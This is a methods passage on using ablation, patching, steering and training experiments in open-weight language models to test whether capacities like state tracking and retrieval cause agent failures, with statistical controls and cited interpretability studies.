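To support a claim about models in general, a researcher should repeat the experiment in models from several families and treat each model's effect as one observation. Suppose five models have specific effects of .20, .25, .15, .05 and .30, each from 95 runs per condition. The mean is .19 and the standard deviation is .096, so the standard error is .096/√5 = .043. With five models, the 95% interval is .19 ± 2.78 × .043, or .07 to .31. Pooling all the runs as if they came from one model would give an interval of .13 to .25, which is too narrow for a general claim.

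The effects also vary more than sampling error alone would produce. Their observed variance is .0093, compared with an expected .005 or so. The difference suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about .065, although five models give only a rough estimate. The true effect in a sixth model could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .4.

The loads should be the same for every model, but their effects in percentage points are hard to compare when models start from different success rates. A drop from 65% to 45% is a change of 0.82 in log-odds. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time under the control load, the same log-odds change would lower success only to 89%. A study should therefore report effects on both scales and leave room for every model's success rate to fall.

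Even if several models depend on a capacity, the diagnostic may not identify which of them will fail under load. A study would need many more models to test whether it does.

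## Degrading a capacity inside the network

A heavier load always changes the agent's input. With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep the task's wording the same and change the network instead. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part made of neurons, which processes each token separately. Activations are the values that heads and neurons produce while the model processes and generates text.

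### Ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher sets the output of chosen heads or neurons to zero, or replaces it with their average output over a set of ordinary texts (mean ablation).

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input. In the score-tracking item, Carol gives 2 points to Leo and the right answer is 12. In a second version, she gives them to James and the right answer is 10. If the researcher runs the original item with one head's output from the second version, and the model answers 10, that head helps carry the update to the answer.

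Steering changes a whole layer's activation h by adding a fixed direction v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers.

A researcher could try to impair state tracking by fine-tuning a model's weights on state-tracking questions with wrong answers, mixed with ordinary examples with right answers to protect other skills. But the model may only learn to answer wrongly when a question looks like the diagnostic. Its diagnostic score would then collapse while it performs as well as before on agent tasks, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that agents don't need to track state. Before running the model as an agent, the researcher should therefore check that it also fails state-tracking problems in a very different form.

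### Choosing components with the diagnostic

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. The equivalent for a language model is a localiser task, a pair of conditions that differ in one demand. For state tracking, the matched items in *WMIP* would serve well, since the updates apply either to the entities in the question or only to others. A researcher could switch off each head in turn and compute

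selectivity = loss on tracking items − loss on control items.

The heads with the highest values form the target set. The researcher fixes the set, confirms its effect on new items and wordings, and only then runs agent tasks with those heads switched off throughout.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how an ablation can go wrong. GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang compared correct ablation code with a natural-looking version taken from an existing program. That version zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads, so it removed part of every head's output. The effects it assigned to the 144 heads had a correlation of only .057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

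Accuracy was also a poor measure because it was 99.5% on the copying task and zero on an arithmetic task meant as a control. Huang used the log-probability of the right answer instead. On items held out from the selection, switching off the top five heads one at a time lowered it by .412 on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about 34%. Switching off random heads from the same layers lowered it by .051. But switching off the same five heads also lowered it by about .27 on arithmetic. The difference between the tasks was not significant (p = .078), and a larger rerun found a smaller difference (p = .274). These heads clearly matter, but perhaps not specifically for copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, whose output feeds all later processing.

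### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Researchers have run such ablations for years on capacities that resemble memory. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so after "A B ... A" they make B more likely. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) ablated these heads in small models and greatly reduced in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of the prompt to predict later ones. They considered their evidence only suggestive for models with feed-forward layers, which include nearly all models in use. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating induction heads lowered performance by up to 18.3% even on tasks the models had almost mastered, and that ablating random heads lowered it much less.

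Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. The two kinds score highly on each other's tests, so the researchers excluded the overlapping heads when they ablated either kind. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks taught by examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same in three newer models, but found that induction heads mattered more for predicting later words in ordinary text. Both outcomes measure in-context learning, yet they depend most on different heads. Heads that affect a model's score on a working-memory diagnostic could likewise matter little for an agent's memory of its own actions.

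In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to the design needed here, because they used one test to find attention heads and other tests to measure the damage from switching them off. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. A head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence's tokens for which the head attended most strongly to the token the model was copying. After about 600 such tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on new hidden sentences below 50, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage.

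Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on other tasks. Scores on questions about recent news articles fell by 9.2% and 23.1% with retrieval heads switched off, but did not fall significantly with random heads off. Switching off retrieval heads also lowered scores on mathematics and general-knowledge questions when the model wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, neither kind of ablation made much difference, although a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score may already be too low to fall far. Agents constantly refer back to instructions and earlier results, so retrieval heads are a plausible place to look for a cause of unreliability, though Wu and colleagues did not test agents.

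### State tracking

Researchers who ablate a model's "working memory" assume that the model stores a current state somewhere. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence against this. They told models which objects were in seven boxes, gave a series of instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then asked the models to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token of this sentence.

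Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is 50%). Probes for which box held an object, if any, were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%), counting only objects the text had mentioned. The second task is harder, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but if the model had kept a complete record of the boxes, the second kind of probe should have scored much higher than 30%. The model also did not appear to work through the changes in order across its layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that it gathers the relevant facts in parallel when the question becomes clear. It handles removal with a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, which causes predictable errors. Cancelling the tag corrected some of them.

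The same shortcut would work on the score-tracking diagnostic. Leo's final score is his starting score plus all his gains and losses, in any order, so a model can add them up at the end without keeping a running total. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that final answers can't show whether a model maintained a state or recomputed it. If the model recomputes the score, there is no stored state to delete, so the ablation has to target the attention heads that collect the updates when the model answers.

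Models can also reach the same answer in different ways. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models computing the result of successive rearrangements. Some models combined the rearrangements across their layers. Others first computed whether the result amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, then worked out the rest separately. Patching between inputs that agreed or disagreed on this odd-even property distinguished the two methods. Switching off the odd-even computation would impair only the models that use it, so a researcher has to repeat the localiser in each model instead of copying a list of heads from another model.

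### Executive control

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that leading models fail at the Stroop task when they have to name the ink colours of a long list of words. According to the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o's accuracy when the words and colours didn't match fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the attention architecture, which they say lacks executive control. But the experiment varied the length of the list, not anything inside the network, so the decline could also be due to, say, difficulty in reading a crowded image.

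In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into more interpretable features, to InternVL 3.5 4B. Ablating one group of features in layers 24 and 25 significantly increased Stroop errors but hardly affected trials where word and colour matched. The matching trials are a good control for general damage because they use the same images, answers and format. A natural next step would be to test the ablated model on agent tasks, for example ones where an instruction conflicts with a habitual action.

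### Interventions on a working agent

No published study appears to have chosen components with a cognitive diagnostic and then measured how removing them affects success on agent tasks. The closest is *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which examines one kind of failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acting on live websites. At each step the agent received a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist, weren't on the list.

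The researchers tried to repair these errors by amplifying some attention heads and damping feed-forward layers, and by steering along the direction a probe had learned. The last column below gives the estimated share of invalid actions after each repair, calculated from the published rates and the original 32.6%.

| Intervention | Invalid actions repaired (%) | Valid actions broken (%) | Invalid actions afterwards (%) |
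|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination of heads and layers | 8.9 | 2.4 | 31 |
| The same, with the heads of a further layer | 5.9 | 27.6 | 49 |
| Steering | 85 | 7 | 10 |

Steering affects the error but doesn't identify a capacity, because the direction separates valid from invalid actions whatever makes them differ. Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format. A valid action can still be wrong for the task, so the repair rates don't show how many more tasks the agent would complete.

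A plausible guess about which capacity is at fault can be wrong. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong tool and found that the model had usually paid most attention to the right one. Ablating the attention heads that look up tools would therefore target a step that often works even when the model chooses wrongly.

### Matching random ablations on general damage

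Switching off any large set of attention heads makes a model worse at many things. This general damage can lower agent success much more than it lowers scores on short tests, because a long task gives the agent many more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

Most studies compare ablating the target heads with ablating an equal number of random heads. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) also matches the number in each layer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in a Mistral model fell sharply whether the researchers ablated the heads they had identified or others, which shows why random controls are needed. But ablating equal numbers of heads may not do equal damage, because the target heads may be more active. A stricter control ablates enough random heads to cause the same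 loss of general ability as ablating the target heads. The percentages below are invented.

| Version of the model | Tracking diagnostic | General benchmarks | Agent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| 30 target heads off | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 30 random heads off, same layers | 88 | 69 | 57 |
| 90 random heads off, same layers | 80 | 65 | 48 |

Ablating the target heads appears to lower the agent's score by 22 points more than ablating 30 random heads, but only 13 points more than a random ablation that does equal general damage. The benchmarks used to match the damage should require little tracking, or matching will remove part of the effect. They should also include some long outputs, where small faults accumulate. The researcher should choose the random sets on half of the benchmark items and check them on the other half, since some sets will match only by chance.

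One random set isn't enough, because some sets happen to contain an important head. With B random sets, of which k lower agent success at least as much as the target set does, Huang's formula for the p-value gives

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Reaching p = .05 takes at least 19 random sets of heads, even if none of them does as much harm as the targeted set. At 100 agent runs per set, the random sets require 1,900 runs, and each set's success rate still has a standard error of about five points. Huang could use 1,000 random draws because he reused the measured effects of single heads, which is impossible when heads have to be switched off together in a working agent.

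The kind of error an agent makes also helps show whether an ablation impaired the intended capacity. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified one feed-forward layer tenfold, the agent wrote a meaningless string of zeros, whereas its usual error was to invent plausible search boxes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), ablated models sometimes kept reasoning and never reached the phrase that introduces the final answer. An ablation that impairs tracking should instead produce well-formed actions based on outdated records.

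### Unnatural activations

A head's output is seldom exactly zero, so zero ablation may make later layers fail by giving them values unlike those in training. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a drop in performance then doesn't show that the head was important. Replacing the output with its average is less extreme, but the head may never produce that average either. Hanna et al. prefer patching because the inserted values come from a real input.

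Patching is difficult in agents because it needs a second input that differs from the first in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from its list of available actions. This produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged. Inserting an attention head's values from randomly chosen agent runs is more practical, though it replaces useful information with irrelevant information instead of just removing it.

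Gentler methods can also be too weak. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation because the forms of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. A study of agents should use at least two methods, and a specific effect is more credible if each method produces it. Comparing against random ablations also helps, because they create unnatural activations too.

### Compensation

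If several heads do the same job, switching off one may change nothing. In Wu and colleagues' models, weaker retrieval heads still recovered part of the hidden sentence after the strongest were switched off. To deal with this, researchers can switch off heads cumulatively. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this starting with the most important heads, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Starting with the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only after almost all the heads were off.

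One head's effect depends on which others are missing, so adding up single-head effects can mislead. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Restoring one head often ended the resemblance, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled text and only 13% looked like normal speech.

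Agents can also compensate by rereading what they have written. Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the model's internal record of the action list, but in about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover the name from its history. An ablated agent may likewise read a record's current value from its notes, so the researcher should check that the ablation also lowers diagnostic scores in the middle of agent sessions.

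### Components with several functions

A head that helps with tracking may also do something else that agents need. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same kinds of heads in two tasks, one about who received an object and one about the colours of objects. If the target heads also help the model copy file names exactly, removing them could make an agent fail even if its tracking still worked. Matching on general benchmarks won't reveal this unless the benchmarks require exact copying.

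Researchers can address this by testing the ablated model on a range of narrow skills that agents use, such as copying names, following formats and choosing tools, and excluding heads that matter for those skills from the target set. Ablating a second set, chosen for one of those other skills, should produce a different pattern of failures. If some overlap is unavoidable, the researcher can claim only that the agent depends on these heads.

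Even a head with one known function may not store the information its name suggests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads that a model needed for a task and that often contained readable information about it. Copying their activations into a different prompt did not reliably transfer that information. An ablation can show that a model needs certain heads for tracking, but not that those heads store the tracked state.

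### How much of the effect passes through the capacity

In the invented example, the target ablation costs the agent 13 points more than the matched random ablation. Causal mediation analysis tries to divide this loss into a part that passes through tracking and a part that doesn't. The diagnostic and the agent tasks are separate runs, so the unit of analysis is an altered version of the model. A researcher might create 40 versions with different subsets of target heads off and 40 with matched random sets off, then fit

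diagnostic score = i₁ + a × target + error

agent success = i₂ + c × target + b × diagnostic score + error

where "target" is 1 for the versions with target heads off and 0 for the others. The part that passes through tracking is a × b, and c is the rest. If the target ablation lowers the diagnostic by 30 points more than the random one, and each of those points is worth .3 points of agent success, then 9 of the 13 points pass through tracking.

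This calculation assumes that, within each group of versions, nothing else affects both the diagnostic score and agent success. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the researcher assigned the ablations but not the resulting diagnostic scores. Suppose tracking has no effect on the agent, but some versions are worse at following instructions. If these differences account for 30% of the variance in diagnostic scores, and lower agent success by one point for every point they take off the diagnostic score, b will still be .3. The analysis would attribute 9 points to tracking when the true figure is zero. Noise in the diagnostic instead makes b too small. With a repeatability of .70 within the groups, a true b of .3 would appear as .21.

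Displaying the current values to the agent in randomly chosen runs, as in the rescue condition for loads, avoids much of this problem. If the display shrinks the gap between target and random ablation from 13 points to 4, for example, then about 9 points of the loss depend on the agent having to track the values itself, unless the display also compensates for other damage from the target ablation, such as poor reading of long records.

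### Training the capacity up

The reverse experiment is to train a model in the capacity and see whether it becomes a more reliable agent. Psychologists have tried this with people's working memory. Practice improves scores on the trained task and similar ones, but it usually produces little or no gain in reasoning or schoolwork compared with a control group that also does a demanding activity. People seem to learn skills for the particular task more than they enlarge a general capacity.

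A language model could do the same, for example by learning a shortcut for adding up gains and losses in sentences about points. The training data should therefore include many kinds of changing state, and the researcher should test the model on tracking problems unlike any in that data before running it as an agent. A control copy needs the same amount of training on text of the same length and format that doesn't require tracking changes.

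Suppose tracking practice raises the diagnostic score from 50% to 90% and agent success from 40% to 46%, while control practice leaves the diagnostic score at 52% and raises agent success to 45%. Nearly all of the agent's gain then comes from something other than tracking, such as practice in giving answers in the required form. A gain specific to tracking may also be small and require many runs to detect. Detecting a difference between 40% and 45% success with 80% power takes about 1,530 independent runs per condition. The researcher should also train several copies under each condition, because two training runs on the same data can produce agents whose success rates differ by more than five percentage points.

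If the agent doesn't improve after training, the capacity may still be necessary, since the agent may already have enough of it for its tasks. The training experiment is most useful on tasks where the agent makes errors because it uses outdated values and where showing it the current values helps. On these tasks, the developer knows that better tracking could raise the success rate.
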